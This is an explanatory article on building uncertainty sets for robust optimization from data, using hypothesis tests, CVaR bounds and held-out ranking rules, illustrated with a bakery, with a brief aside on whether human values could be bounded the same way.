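# Building uncertainty sets from data with statistical tests, and whether human values could be bounded the same way

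## What is an uncertainty set, and what can a sample tell us about its size?

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions that depend on quantities nobody knows yet. The modeller specifies the set of values an unknown quantity might take, called the uncertainty set, then looks for the best decision that works for all of them. The size of the set is largely up to the modeller, and for a long time modellers chose it by judgement and assumption. Since the early 2000s, researchers have developed ways to derive the size from data, with a stated probability of getting it wrong. The same question of size arises for a set of possible human values that someone might want an AI system to respect all at once, but it is much less clear what the data would be.

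Take a bakery that has to decide each morning how many loaves to bake. Let x be the number of loaves and u the number that customers will ask for. The baker wants nobody to leave without bread, which means u − x ≤ 0. For a general decision the condition reads f(u, x) ≤ 0, and here f(u, x) is just u − x. Since u is unknown, the baker picks a set U of demands and requires that

f(u, x) ≤ 0 for all u in U.

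This is a robust constraint. If U runs from 0 to 120, the baker has to bake at least 120 loaves.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and every unsold loaf costs $2. The baker does not know this, but someone who did could work out the result of each choice of U.

| Largest demand in U, and so loaves baked | Chance of running out on a given day | Days short in a 300-day year | Average daily cost of unsold loaves |
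|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15.9% | 48 | $43 |
| 133 | 4.9% | 15 | $67 |
| 147 | 0.9% | 3 | $94 |
| 160 | 0.1% | 0.4 | $120 |

Baking 133 loaves a day instead of 120 costs a little under $24 more a day and prevents about 33 days of empty shelves a year, but going from 147 to 160 costs about $26 a day and prevents only two or three. A bell curve has no upper end, so no finite set covers every possible demand, and the baker eventually has to accept a small chance of running out.

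### Sizing a set without data

Only the largest element of U matters when there is a single product, but the shape of the set also matters when there are several. Suppose the bakery sells 100 products that share one oven, and demand for each averages 100 and lies between 80 and 120. The oven's capacity x has to cover their total demand.

The oldest approach uses only the bounds. In lecture slides on robust optimization, Nemirovski traces it to A. L. Soyster's 1973 work on linear programs. He describes the unknown data as "uncertain-but-bounded", meaning they can lie anywhere in a given set, and the model assumes no probability distribution. The bakery would then need a capacity of 12,000, enough for all 100 products to peak on the same day.

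That much oven capacity may never be needed, so a modeller can add a budget, which caps the number of products that reach their upper limit together. A budget of 25 reduces the capacity to 10,000 + 25 × 20 = 10,500. But the bounds don't determine whether the budget should be 10, 25 or 60, so the modeller has to judge how much bad luck to plan for.

Assuming independence can supply the missing reason. If the 100 demands vary independently, high and low ones tend to cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities) the probability that the total exceeds 10,000 + t is at most exp(−t²/80,000). Setting this bound to 5% gives t ≈ 490 and so a capacity of 10,490, the same as a budget of 24.5 products would give. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2013) says that the established proposals for uncertainty sets combine reasoning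 in advance with mild structural assumptions, for instance that the components are independent while their individual distributions remain unknown.

The 5% figure holds only if the demands are independent. If a public holiday sends the whole town to the bakery, all 100 demands rise together, and the calculation does not account for this. Even when the assumption is true, the bound can be larger than necessary, because it has to hold for the worst distribution that fits the assumption. If each demand were spread evenly between 80 and 120, a capacity of about 10,190 would already be enough on 95% of days. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) criticize such bounds for this in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, but acknowledge that they can handle extremely small failure probabilities, for which a method that relies on sampling would need an enormous amount of data.

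Computation limits the choice of shape as well. A robust constraint is really one inequality for each point of U, usually infinitely many, and a solver can only cope if the worst point has a formula. Ellipsoids have one. Let the constraint be aᵀx ≤ b, where the coefficients a are uncertain and lie in an ellipsoid with centre a₀, shape matrix Δ and radius ρ. As Hong and colleagues recall from earlier work, the whole family of inequalities is then equivalent to

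a₀ᵀx + ρ‖Δᵀx‖ ≤ b,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The middle term is the safety margin. It grows in proportion to ρ, so for a given decision a doubling of the radius doubles the margin.

### The chance constraint and its two probabilities

Now let the baker, back to selling one kind of loaf, keep a record of demand over N days, including requests that came in after the shelves were empty. The usual assumption is that the record is an i.i.d. sample, short for "independent and identically distributed": each day's demand is a separate draw from one distribution P\*, which stays the same from day to day and which nobody knows. Under that assumption the baker can say what an acceptable chance of failure means. Writing ũ for the random demand on a future day, the requirement is

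P\*( f(ũ, x) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This is a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and others introduced the idea in the late 1950s, and engineers and planners have since applied it to reservoirs, inventories and production. The violation level ε is the largest acceptable probability that the constraint fails. Hong and colleagues add that the formulation does not suit every problem, notably those where the uncertain quantity is fixed but unknown.

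One way to satisfy the chance constraint is to find a set U that contains ũ with probability at least 1 − ε. The robust constraint ensures that f(ũ, x) ≤ 0 whenever ũ is in U, so f(ũ, x) ≤ 0 holds with probability at least 1 − ε. U doesn't always need to be this large, because smaller sets sometimes also guarantee the chance constraint.

The baker has to find such a set without knowing P\*. Suppose the baker makes as many loaves as the highest demand of the last 20 days, and the target is ε = 5%. This rule misses the target if demand on all 20 days was below the level that true demand exceeds on 5% of days. Each day falls below that level with probability 0.95, and all 20 do with probability 0.95²⁰, so about 36% of bakers who followed this rule would have a set that is too small, and they could not tell from their records. With 100 days of records, the figure drops to 0.6%.

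This calls for a second number, the sampling failure probability α. The correct statement of the guarantee has one probability inside the other: *with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, the decision based on that sample satisfies its constraint with probability at least 1 − ε over the future outcome.* In symbols, with P_S for probability over samples,

P_S( P\*( f(ũ, x) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

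Hong and colleagues nest the two probabilities in the same way.

Merging the two probabilities into a single figure hides the risk of an unlucky sample, as the 20-day rule shows. Averaged over all possible samples and all possible next days, the chance that tomorrow's demand exceeds the highest of the last 20 days is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, since each of the 21 days is equally likely to be the highest. The rule therefore meets the baker's 5% target on average, but only because lucky samples, which give a set larger than necessary, make up for unlucky ones. An individual baker has one sample and may use it for a year. The failures counted by ε are occasional shortages scattered over the days, whereas an unlucky sample makes the bakery run short more often than planned for as long as it keeps using the same set.

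We still need assumptions when we have data, since the guarantee above depends on the days being i.i.d. Bertsimas and colleagues claim that their method, by adding a sample to the structural assumptions modellers already made, gives a similar kind of guarantee with a much smaller set.

### Hypothesis tests

Their method starts from the hypothesis test, which checks a claim about the unknown distribution, such as "average demand is 100 loaves". This claim is called the null hypothesis. The analyst computes a statistic T from the sample, and T is larger the worse the data fit the claim. If T exceeds a threshold Γ, the analyst rejects the claim. Otherwise the analyst cannot rule it out on this data, which is much weaker than showing that it is true.

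The threshold Γ depends on the level α of the test, which is commonly 1%, 5% or 10%. The analyst sets Γ so that, if the claim is true, the probability of drawing a sample that leads to its rejection is at most α. This is a probability over samples, as in the guarantee for the bakery. When an analyst uses a test to construct an uncertainty set, α becomes the set's sampling failure probability.

Suppose 25 days of records have a mean of 104 loaves and a standard deviation of 20. Student's t-test of the claim that the true mean is μ₀ uses the statistic

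T = |μ̂ − μ₀| / (σ̂/√N),

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the sample. Bertsimas and colleagues use this test as their example too, but their preprint has the denominator as σ̂√N, a misprint that would make the error of a mean grow with more data. For μ₀ = 100 the statistic is 4/4 = 1. The threshold for 25 observations at a level of 5% is 2.06, so the claim survives. For μ₀ = 95 the statistic is 2.25 and the analyst rejects it. Trying every possible μ₀ leaves the means from 95.7 to 112.3, and this collection of surviving claims is the confidence region of the test. The 5% holds exactly only if demand follows a bell curve, which the test assumes and does not check.

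### A parameter, the next outcome, or the whole distribution

The interval from 95.7 to 112.3 loaves is a set for average demand, and it would mislead a baker who used it as an uncertainty set for demand itself. Statisticians use different names for the two kinds of set. Luko and Brown, writing for the standards organization ASTM, distinguish a confidence interval, which is for an unknown parameter such as a mean, from a prediction interval, which is for one or more future observations, and a tolerance interval, which is for a specified proportion of the population.

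The same 25 days give quite different numbers for each. Only the upper end matters to the baker, so take one-sided bounds at 95% and keep the bell-curve assumption:

| What the bound is for | Upper bound, in loaves |
|---|---|
| The average demand | 110.8 |
| Tomorrow's demand | 138.9 |
| At least 95% of all days' demands, with 95% confidence | 149.8 |

If the true mean and standard deviation are 104 and 20, a baker who bakes 111 loaves runs out on about 36% of days. With 2,500 days of data and the same sample mean and standard deviation, the bound for the average falls to 104.7, and a baker who bakes to that bound runs out on nearly half of days. The bound for tomorrow's demand falls only to 136.9, because more data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the day-to-day variation in demand.

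For some decisions, the uncertainty set only needs to contain the average. A bakery signing a contract for a year's flour, for example, cares mostly about mean demand. In that case there is an α but no ε, because the mean is a fixed number that future draws can't change. The same would be true of a set of possible human values if there were one fixed set of values for it to contain.

The bounds in the last two rows of the table differ by about 11 loaves because only the larger one accounts for α. The bound of 138.9 holds with 95% probability on average over samples and next days, as the 20-day rule roughly did. The bound of 149.8 is a tolerance bound. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data determination of statistical tolerance intervals* defines tolerance intervals as including at least a specified proportion of the population with a specified confidence level. It offers one procedure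 for normal distributions and another that assumes only that the distribution is continuous. Terminology in optimization is looser. Hong and colleagues call their sets prediction sets, but their guarantee specifies both a proportion and a confidence level, like that of a tolerance interval. They obtain it by setting the size on held-out data, observations kept apart from those that determined the shape.

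A set can also be built to contain the distribution P\* itself. Each element is then a whole distribution, which describes how often every level of demand occurs. Bertsimas and colleagues use the term confidence region for the set of all distributions that fit the test's assumptions and that the test does not reject. If the assumptions are valid, the region contains P\* with probability at least 1 − α. The region alone doesn't determine how much bread to bake. Suppose it includes a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 18, and another with mean 110 and standard deviation 25. To keep the chance of running out at 5%, the baker would need about 130 loaves under the first and 151 under the second. Either could be the true distribution, so the baker has to plan for the most demanding one in the region. Turning that requirement into a set of demands takes a further step.

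## How does a hypothesis test become an uncertainty set?

A confidence region is a collection of distributions, but a robust constraint needs a set of outcomes, such as demands. Bertsimas and colleagues convert the first into the second using the Value at Risk, the level that a random quantity exceeds with probability at most ε. The figures of 130 and 151 loaves were Values at Risk, the levels that demand exceeds on 5% of days under two of the bell curves in the region.

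With several products, the quantity that matters depends on the decision. Write v for a list of weights, one for each product. If the weights are the oven space that each item takes up, then vᵀu is the space needed to bake the demands u, and if they are grams of flour, vᵀu is the flour. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of demands. For a distribution P, the Value at Risk in the direction v is

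VaR_ε(v) = inf{ t : P(vᵀũ ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε }.

A set of demands also has a level in each direction, given by its support function, which is the largest value that vᵀu reaches in the set:

δ\*(v | U) = sup{ vᵀu : u in U }.

The method compares the two. It has three steps, for values of α and ε chosen in advance:

1. Take the confidence region of a hypothesis test at level α.
2. Find a function g(v) that is at least as large as the Value at Risk in every direction v, under every distribution in the region. It must be convex and positively homogeneous, which means that g(λv) = λg(v) for every λ > 0.
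3. Take the closed convex set U whose support function is g.

Step 3 relies on a standard theorem of convex analysis. If g is convex, positively homogeneous and finite everywhere, then it is the support function of exactly one nonempty, closed and bounded convex set. That set consists of the points u with vᵀu ≤ g(v) for every v. The 2013 preprint does not state that g must be finite, but Bertsimas and colleagues require g to be closed and finite-valued in the 2018 published version.

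This requirement limits which tests are useful. Suppose an investor tests only the average of a daily gain or loss and assumes nothing else about its distribution. The confidence region then includes distributions that put slightly more than ε probability on an enormous loss and offset it with gains on all other days. That loss can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case Value at Risk is infinite and no bounded set meets the requirement. The test and its assumptions must together restrict the tail of the distribution.

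### Tests and confidence regions

A hypothesis test can be pictured as a table with a row for every sample the baker might draw and a column for every candidate distribution. A cell has a tick if the test, given that sample, does not reject that candidate. The ticks in a column mark the samples for which the test does not reject that candidate, and the ticks in a row mark the candidates that make up the confidence region for that sample.

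Both readings use the same ticks, so the region contains the true distribution P\* exactly when the test does not reject P\*. The test and the region therefore share the same α. Running infinitely many tests at a level of 5% requires no correction for their number, because only one column belongs to the true distribution, and the region misses P\* only if the test for that column rejects it.

The correspondence also works in reverse, because any confidence region defines a test that rejects whatever lies outside it. Bertsimas and colleagues use this to reinterpret as tests earlier data-driven methods that were not described that way, including those of Calafiore and El Ghaoui and of Delage and Ye. They can then recompute each test's threshold with the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a statistic varies.

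### Why the set gives the guarantee

The guarantee is easiest to see for a linear constraint, vᵀu ≤ b. The robust constraint is δ\*(v | U) ≤ b, and the chance constraint is VaR_ε(v) ≤ b. If the support function δ\*(v | U) is at least as large as the Value at Risk VaR_ε(v), the robust constraint implies the chance constraint.

The result of Bertsimas and colleagues covers every constraint f(u, x) ≤ 0 in which f is concave in u. To see why, let C be the set of outcomes for which the constraint fails, those with f(u, x) > 0. On the line segment between two points of C, the concave function f never drops below the smaller of its end values, so the whole segment lies in C, which makes C convex. If x satisfies the robust constraint, C and U share no points, and since both are convex, a flat plane fits between them. Let v be the direction perpendicular to the plane, pointing away from U. Every failing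 outcome then has vᵀu > δ\*(v | U). Since δ\*(v | U) is at least VaR_ε(v), this inequality holds with probability at most ε, so the constraint fails with probability at most ε.

The plane's position depends on f and x, so the comparison has to hold in every direction. Bertsimas and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the support function falls below the Value at Risk in even one direction v, some linear constraint holds throughout U but fails with probability greater than ε. One such constraint is vᵀu ≤ b with b = δ\*(v | U), because this b is below the level that vᵀũ exceeds with probability ε.

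So far the distribution was known. When it is unknown, the sample gives a region that contains the true distribution P\* with probability at least 1 − α. If the region contains P\*, the Value at Risk under P\* is at most the worst Value at Risk in the region, which is at most g(v), the support function of U. The argument for a known distribution then applies to P\*. This argument fails only if the sample gives a region that misses P\*, which does not depend on x, so the guarantee covers all decisions at once. The baker can therefore let a computer search for the cheapest decision after seeing the data without weakening the guarantee.

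The support function is useful in computation too. Bertsimas and colleagues build on a theorem of Ben-Tal and others, by which the robust constraint is equivalent, under mild conditions, to the existence of a v with

δ\*(v | U) − f_\*(v, x) ≤ 0, where f_\*(v, x) = inf over u of { vᵀu − f(u, x) }.

(The preprint has a supremum in the definition of f_\*, where an infimum is needed.) One inequality with an extra variable v replaces infinitely many. The first term depends only on the set and the second only on the constraint, so a modeller can work out a set's support function once and use it with many different constraints.

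### A set that misses most days

This argument holds even if U contains the outcome with probability less than 1 − ε. Suppose a baker sells ten products and knows that their demands are independent and follow bell curves, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The weighted total vᵀũ then also follows a bell curve, and at ε = 5% its Value at Risk is its mean plus 32.9 times the length of v. This is the support function of a ball with radius 32.9, centred on the point where every demand is 100.

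The ball contains the actual demands on only about 1.2% of days, but it still gives the right oven capacity. The largest total demand in the ball is 1,000 + 32.9 × √10, or about 1,104 items, and total demand exceeds that on exactly 5% of days. A ball large enough to contain the demands on 95% of days would have a radius of 85.6 and require a capacity of about 1,271, which total demand would exceed on roughly one day in 100,000.

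On most days when demand falls outside the smaller ball, it is high for some products and low for others, so the total still fits in the oven. As Bertsimas and colleagues point out, the probability that the outcome lies in U is generally lower than the probability that the constraint holds.

The smaller ball may not give enough protection if the constraint isn't concave in demand. Suppose the ten products don't share an oven, and the baker makes 132.9 of each and requires that none of them run out. No demand in the ball exceeds 132.9 for any product, so this requirement holds throughout U. But the baker has enough of each product on 95% of days, and enough of all ten on only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of them. The theorem doesn't apply because the largest of the ten shortages is a convex function of demand, not a concave one. Any constraint that holds throughout the larger ball would hold on at least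 95% of days, since that ball contains the day's demand on 95% of days.

A modeller may also know limits on the outcome, for example that demand is never negative. If the outcomes within those limits form a closed convex set, the modeller can discard the part of U outside it and keep the guarantee. The separating plane then only has to separate U from the failures that can occur. Bertsimas and colleagues added a theorem on this to the published version.

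### The cost of a convex bound

Step 2 could use the worst Value at Risk directly if it were always convex. For a single bell curve it is convex whenever ε is below one half, which is how we got a ball for the ten-product bakery, but for other distributions it often isn't. For example, suppose two machine parts fail independently, each with probability 4%, and ε is 5%. The Value at Risk of each part's failures is 0, because the chance of a failure is below 5%. But the chance that at least one part fails is 7.8%, so the Value at Risk of the total number of failures is 1.

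No set can match these three values, because the largest total in a set is at most the largest first component plus the largest second component. To allow for a total of 1, U must reach at least 0.5 in one component, although neither component needs any allowance on its own. Some of the set's size therefore comes from the geometry of convex sets and would remain even if the modeller knew the true distribution.

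A common convex bound is the Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR. For a random quantity Z it is

CVaR_ε(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)⁺] / ε },

where E is the average and (Z − t)⁺ is the amount by which Z exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. For a continuous distribution this is the average of the worst ε share of outcomes. The minimum occurs when t is the Value at Risk, and the second term is never negative, so CVaR is never smaller than Value at Risk. For one bakery product with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the two values at ε = 5% are 133 and 141 loaves.

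Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) justify the choice of CVaR in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. Let Z now be the value of the constraint function, so that the constraint fails when Z > 0. The probability of failure is the average of a step function that equals 1 when Z > 0 and 0 otherwise. They replace the step with a nonnegative, nondecreasing convex function ψ that equals 1 at zero and is larger than 1 beyond it. For any scale t > 0, the average of ψ(Z/t) is at least the probability of failure, so a decision that keeps this average at or below ε for some t satisfies the chance constraint.

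A lower ψ gives a tighter bound. A convex function never falls below its tangent at zero, so ψ is never below a ramp that stays at height 0 and then rises along that tangent, which has height 1 at zero. Changing the ramp's slope only changes the scale t. Using the ramp turns the condition into CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ 0, so CVaR is the tightest bound in this family. A method outside the family can do better. For the bell curve, the Value at Risk is already convex, so the extra 8 loaves are unnecessary.

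Nemirovski and Shapiro also note that CVaR can be hard to compute, even for linear constraints with independent variables and simple, known distributions. If there are only a few possible outcomes, though, the average is a short sum.

### Ten failures in a hundred

The simplest case has two outcomes. A machine part either fails during the year (u = 1) or doesn't (u = 0), so one number, the failure rate p, describes the unknown distribution. A workshop has records of 100 such parts, 10 of which failed. We use α = 5% and ε = 20%.

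For step 1, use Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed share of each outcome with the share that a candidate distribution predicts. With N observations and an observed failure rate p̂, the test keeps p if

N(p − p̂)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ 3.84.

The threshold 3.84 is the level that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds with a probability of 5%. (It is a large-sample approximation, so the 5% is also approximate.) Inserting N = 100 and p̂ = 0.1 and multiplying out gives

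103.84p² − 23.84p + 1 ≤ 0,

which holds for failure rates from about 0.055 to 0.174. This is the confidence region.

In step 2, the worst Value at Risk is 0, because even at the highest failure rate that the test does not reject, the part fails with a probability of 17.4%, which is below 20%. CVaR instead averages over the worst 20% of outcomes. At that failure rate, failures make up 0.174/0.2, or 87%, of those outcomes, so the worst CVaR is 0.87. In the opposite direction, where low values of u are bad, the bound is 0. Step 3 then gives the interval from 0 to 0.87.

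Suppose a failure leads to a $1,000 repair, and the workshop wants a cash reserve that covers the bill with a probability of at least 80%. The robust constraint over this set requires about $872. But having no reserve at all would satisfy the chance constraint at every failure rate in the region, since at least 82.6% of parts don't fail, so the smallest set that works here is the single point 0. The $872 is also enough to pay the average bill in the worst fifth of cases, which the chance constraint doesn't require.

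More data would remove only part of the excess. The table keeps the observed failure rate at 10% and changes the number of parts.

| Record | Failure rates the test keeps | Worst Value at Risk | Worst CVaR, and so the top of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 in 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 0 | 0.87 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0 | 0.53 |
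| Rate known to be 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 |

With a known rate of 10%, the convex bound alone raises the top of the set from 0 to 0.50. Not knowing the rate raises it further, to 0.87 with 100 parts, but this second increase shrinks as the records grow. The convex bound also amplifies sampling error. With 100 parts, that error has no effect on the Value at Risk, but CVaR divides the failure rate by ε, so an error of 7 percentage points in the rate raises the top of the set by 0.37. With only 20 parts, the rates that the test does not reject extend above 20%, and then even the Value at Risk requires the full $1,000.

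The same construction works for any finite list of possible outcomes a₀, a₁, and so on. Bertsimas and colleagues define the set as all weighted averages of the outcomes in which each outcome aⱼ has weight at most pⱼ/ε, for some distribution p that Pearson's test does not reject. Dividing by ε lets the weights concentrate on a bad fraction ε of the cases. For the machine part, the weight on failure can be at most 0.174/0.2 = 0.87, as before. Bertsimas and colleagues also show that a solver can handle the resulting constraint as a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem.

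They also illustrate the set with eight possible outcomes at the corners of an octagon, with α and ε both at 10%. With very little data, their set is the whole octagon, the only safe set when only the list of outcomes is known. As data accumulate, it shrinks towards the set defined by the true CVaR. They contrast this with a method that Campi and Garatti analysed, which requires the constraint to hold at every observed data point. For linear constraints, this is equivalent to using the smallest convex set that contains the observations. That set grows with more data until it fills the octagon, because every corner eventually appears in the sample.

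### Choosing ε afterwards, and sharing it among constraints

Pearson's region depends on α and the data but not on ε. If it contains the true distribution, the guarantee holds for every ε between 0 and 1. So with probability at least 1 − α over the sample, the sets for all values of ε are valid together, which Bertsimas and colleagues call a simultaneous guarantee. The workshop can therefore calculate the reserve at 5%, 10% and 20% and compare the costs before deciding which risk to accept.

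A region that changes with ε doesn't allow this. For each ε, the set can be invalid with probability up to α, and the samples that make it invalid can differ from one ε to another. Someone who compares ten levels at α = 5% could face up to a 50% chance that at least one of the ten sets is invalid, and the invalid set may well be the one that appears to give the best objective value.

The simultaneous guarantee also helps when several constraints must all hold, as in the bakery where none of the ten products may run out. The baker can't combine the constraints into one, because their maximum is not concave, so the total allowed failure probability ε̄ is usually divided among them. If constraint j fails with probability at most εⱼ, the probability that any constraint fails is at most the sum of the εⱼ. This is the union bound, or Bonferroni bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are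 related. With ε̄ = 5% and ten products, each gets 0.5%, and the baker makes about 152 of each instead of 133.

Equal shares are simple but can be wasteful. Suppose an extra loaf costs the baker as much as an extra cake, and the standard deviation of demand is 20 for loaves and 5 for cakes. Splitting the 5% risk equally requires a safety stock of 39.2 loaves and 9.8 cakes above average demand, or 49 items in all. Giving the loaves about 4.2% and the cakes about 0.8% requires 34.6 loaves and 12.0 cakes, or 46.6 items. The best split gives more of the risk to the product for which safety is more expensive.

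This calculation treats the distributions as known. When the baker has only a sample, the best shares depend on that sample, and an optimizer will pick shares for which the data happen to make the sets look small. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the probability of a valid result can then be much lower than 1 − α. The simultaneous guarantee prevents this because it covers all possible shares before anyone chooses them. All the sets in their preprint have this guarantee except one, which is designed for data recorded separately for each component. They report a significant benefit from optimized shares in their experiments, though finding the best shares usually requires numerical approximation.

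The union bound is too cautious when failures tend to coincide, even with the best choice of shares. If the ten products always sell out on the same days, stocking 133 of each is enough to keep the total risk at 5%, but the bound counts each of those days ten times and so requires 152. If demands are independent, the excess stock is negligible, because each product's share could rise only from 0.5% to 0.512%.

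*From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* (2010) formulates joint constraints differently, using a classical worst-case bound for the largest of several random quantities, and also allows for correlation. According to Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann's *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints* (2022), it showed that the union bound can be poor even with optimal shares, and that a worst-case CVaR bound can do better when the modeller knows only the mean and covariance of the uncertain quantities. The CVaR bound does better only if the modeller chooses a good scaling factor for each constraint. Later work showed that the bound is exact in this setting with the best factors, but finding them is a non-convex problem.

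## How can the size be set on held-out data?

Under the union bound the baker had to stock 152 of each product, although 133 would be enough if all ten always sell out on the same days. The baker can use past records to check which case applies. For each day, the baker notes the highest demand among the ten products, since a stock that covers it also covers the other nine. The baker then ranks the days by this number to find the stock that would have been enough on 95% of them. This accounts for any relation between the products, so the baker doesn't need to model it.

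Hong and colleagues build a general method on this kind of ranking in a 2017 preprint, which they revised and published in *Management Science* in 2021. Their sets, unlike those of Bertsimas and colleagues, must contain the outcome itself with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee therefore also covers constraints that aren't concave or that combine several inequalities, so the analyst doesn't have to find a convex bound on the Value at Risk or divide ε among constraints. But the set is often larger than a single linear constraint requires, as the ball of radius 85.6 was for the bakery's oven.

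### One number per observation

The analyst splits the sample into two parts, using the first to choose the shape of the set and the second, the held-out data, only to set its size.

A common shape is an ellipsoid. Its centre μ is the mean of the first part of the data, and its proportions come from the covariance matrix Σ of the same observations. The analyst then gives every held-out observation u a single number,

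t(u) = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ),

which measures how far the ellipsoid has to grow to reach u. Suppose loaves have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, cakes have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. A day with demand for 130 loaves and 55 cakes has t = (30/20)² + (5/5)² = 3.25. A day with 130 loaves and 40 cakes has t = 6.25, because 40 cakes is two standard deviations from the mean. The uncertainty set is

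U = { u : t(u) ≤ s },

where s is one of the values of t in the held-out data.

Other shapes need a different t. For a polytope, a shape with flat faces, Hong and colleagues choose a point inside it and measure how far u lies towards each face, as a fraction of the distance to that face. The largest fraction is t(u), so t is 1 on the boundary and 2 where the polytope would have to double in size to reach u. If the data form separate clusters, the analyst can put an ellipsoid around each and use the smallest t value, since u only has to lie in one of them. For an intersection of shapes, u has to lie in all of them, so t is the largest value. The baker's ranking by highest demand is an example, with one upper limit for each product.

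### Which ranked value to use

Let n be the number of held-out observations, and sort their t values from smallest to largest. The analyst sets s equal to the r-th smallest, where r is the smallest rank that satisfies

Σ (from k = 0 to r − 1) C(n, k) (1 − ε)ᵏ εⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − α.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k observations out of n. The left side is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − ε is at most r − 1.

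To prove this, let q be the level that t(ũ) exceeds with probability exactly ε. If s is at least q, the set contains the future outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. The set is therefore too small only if s, the r-th smallest held-out value, is below q, which happens when at least r of the held-out values are below q. Each value is below q independently with probability 1 − ε, so the number below q is binomial. The rule picks r so that this number is at most r − 1 with probability at least 1 − α.

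This argument treats t as a fixed function, so the shape must come from separate data. Observations used to determine the shape would tend to lie closer to its centre than new ones. Once the first part of the sample has fixed t, the held-out values are independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee holds for every possible first part, so it also holds on average over them. Hong and colleagues assume that t(ũ) has a continuous distribution, so that no two values tie. Demand in whole loaves can tie, but the set still misses its target with probability at most α.

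The proof also requires the held-out data to be observed values of the quantity that the set must contain. The baker has a record of actual demands to rank. The rule wouldn't work for a fixed parameter that nobody ever observes, because there would be no values to rank.

If the sample is too small, no rank works. Even the largest of n values lies below q with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and this must be at most α, which gives

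n ≥ log α / log(1 − ε).

When α and ε are both 5%, the right side is 58.4, so the analyst needs at least 59 held-out observations. The same calculation in reverse, starting from 20 days of data, gives the 36% of samples in which the baker's rule failed.

Lowering the violation level ε requires far more additional data than raising the confidence 1 − α. With ε at 5%, reducing α from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum number of held-out outcomes from 59 to 135. With α at 5%, reducing ε from 5% to 0.1% raises it from 59 to 2,995, because the data must include some outcomes from the rare tail that the set is supposed to reach.

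With 60 held-out days and both probabilities at 5%, the binomial sum is 0.954 for the largest value and 0.808 for the second largest, so the analyst has to use the largest. With 100 days, the sum is 0.963 for the second largest value and 0.882 for the third largest, so the analyst uses the second largest, which leaves one held-out day outside the set.

### How much the set covers

The analyst never learns the set's true coverage, which is the probability that it contains the next outcome, but Hong and colleagues give its exact distribution over repeated samples. If F is the distribution function of t(ũ), then F(t(ũ)) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the coverage has the same distribution as the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. This is a Beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1 and mean r/(n + 1).

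This result does not depend on the shape, the number of products or the distribution of demand, so it shows in advance how the rule will behave. The table applies it to a bakery with one product, where t is demand. If the baker knew the bell curve, 133 loaves would be enough.

| Held-out days | Value used | Chance that the set misses the 5% target | Average chance of running out | Typical (median) stock |
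|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | largest | 4.6% | 1.6% | 145 |
| 92 | largest | 0.9% | 1.1% | 149 |
| 93 | second largest | 5.0% | 2.1% | 142 |
| 100 | second largest | 3.7% | 2.0% | 143 |
| 1,000 | 39th largest | 4.3% | 3.9% | 135 |

With 60 days, coverage lies between 95.1% and 99.9% in nine samples out of ten. The baker has to aim for average coverage well above 95% so that it falls below 95% in no more than 5% of samples, which typically means 12 more loaves than necessary. With 1,000 days, that range is about 95% to 97%, and the typical excess falls to 2 loaves. Hong and colleagues prove that coverage converges to 1 − ε and confidence to 1 − α as the held-out sample grows.

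Adding days doesn't steadily reduce the stock, because the rank must be a whole number. With 59 to 92 days, the baker must use the largest value, which tends to rise with each extra day. With 93 days, the baker can use the second largest, which typically reduces the stock by about 7 loaves. The rule can leave out another observation at 124, 153 and 181 days. An analyst who can choose how to split the data does best to hold out one of these numbers.

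### Why 59 observations are enough in any dimension

The minimum of 59 is the same for one product or a thousand, because t reduces each observation to one number before the ranking. It doesn't depend on the number of decision variables either, because the set covers the outcome itself, and the optimizer can pick any decision that is safe for every outcome in the set.

Scenario sampling, the method that Campi and Garatti analysed, instead looks for the best decision that satisfies the constraint at every observed data point. For the same two probabilities of 5%, it needs 2,331 observations when there are 100 decision variables, against 59 for the held-out rule. With a single decision variable, both methods need 59. The difference arises because scenario sampling uses the same data to choose the decision and to support the guarantee, and each extra variable gives the decision more freedom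 to fit that sample. The guarantee has the same form for both methods. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states it for scenario sampling as a violation probability of at most ε, with a chosen confidence.

The 59 observations guarantee that the set is large enough, but they don't show how much larger than necessary it is. For the ten-product bakery, the larger ball had a radius of 4.3 standard deviations, although a margin of 1.6 was enough for the oven. With 100 products, the radius would be 11.2 and a margin of 1.6 would still be enough. The excess capacity therefore grows with the number of products, while the required sample stays at 59.

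A poor shape makes this worse. For the loaves and cakes, an ellipse with the right proportions extends to about 12 cakes above the average. A circle with the same coverage extends to about 40, because its radius must be large enough for the loaves, which vary four times as much. Hong and colleagues warn in the published version that an arbitrary shape, although valid, is "likely extremely conservative", and recommend setting aside some data to learn a better one.

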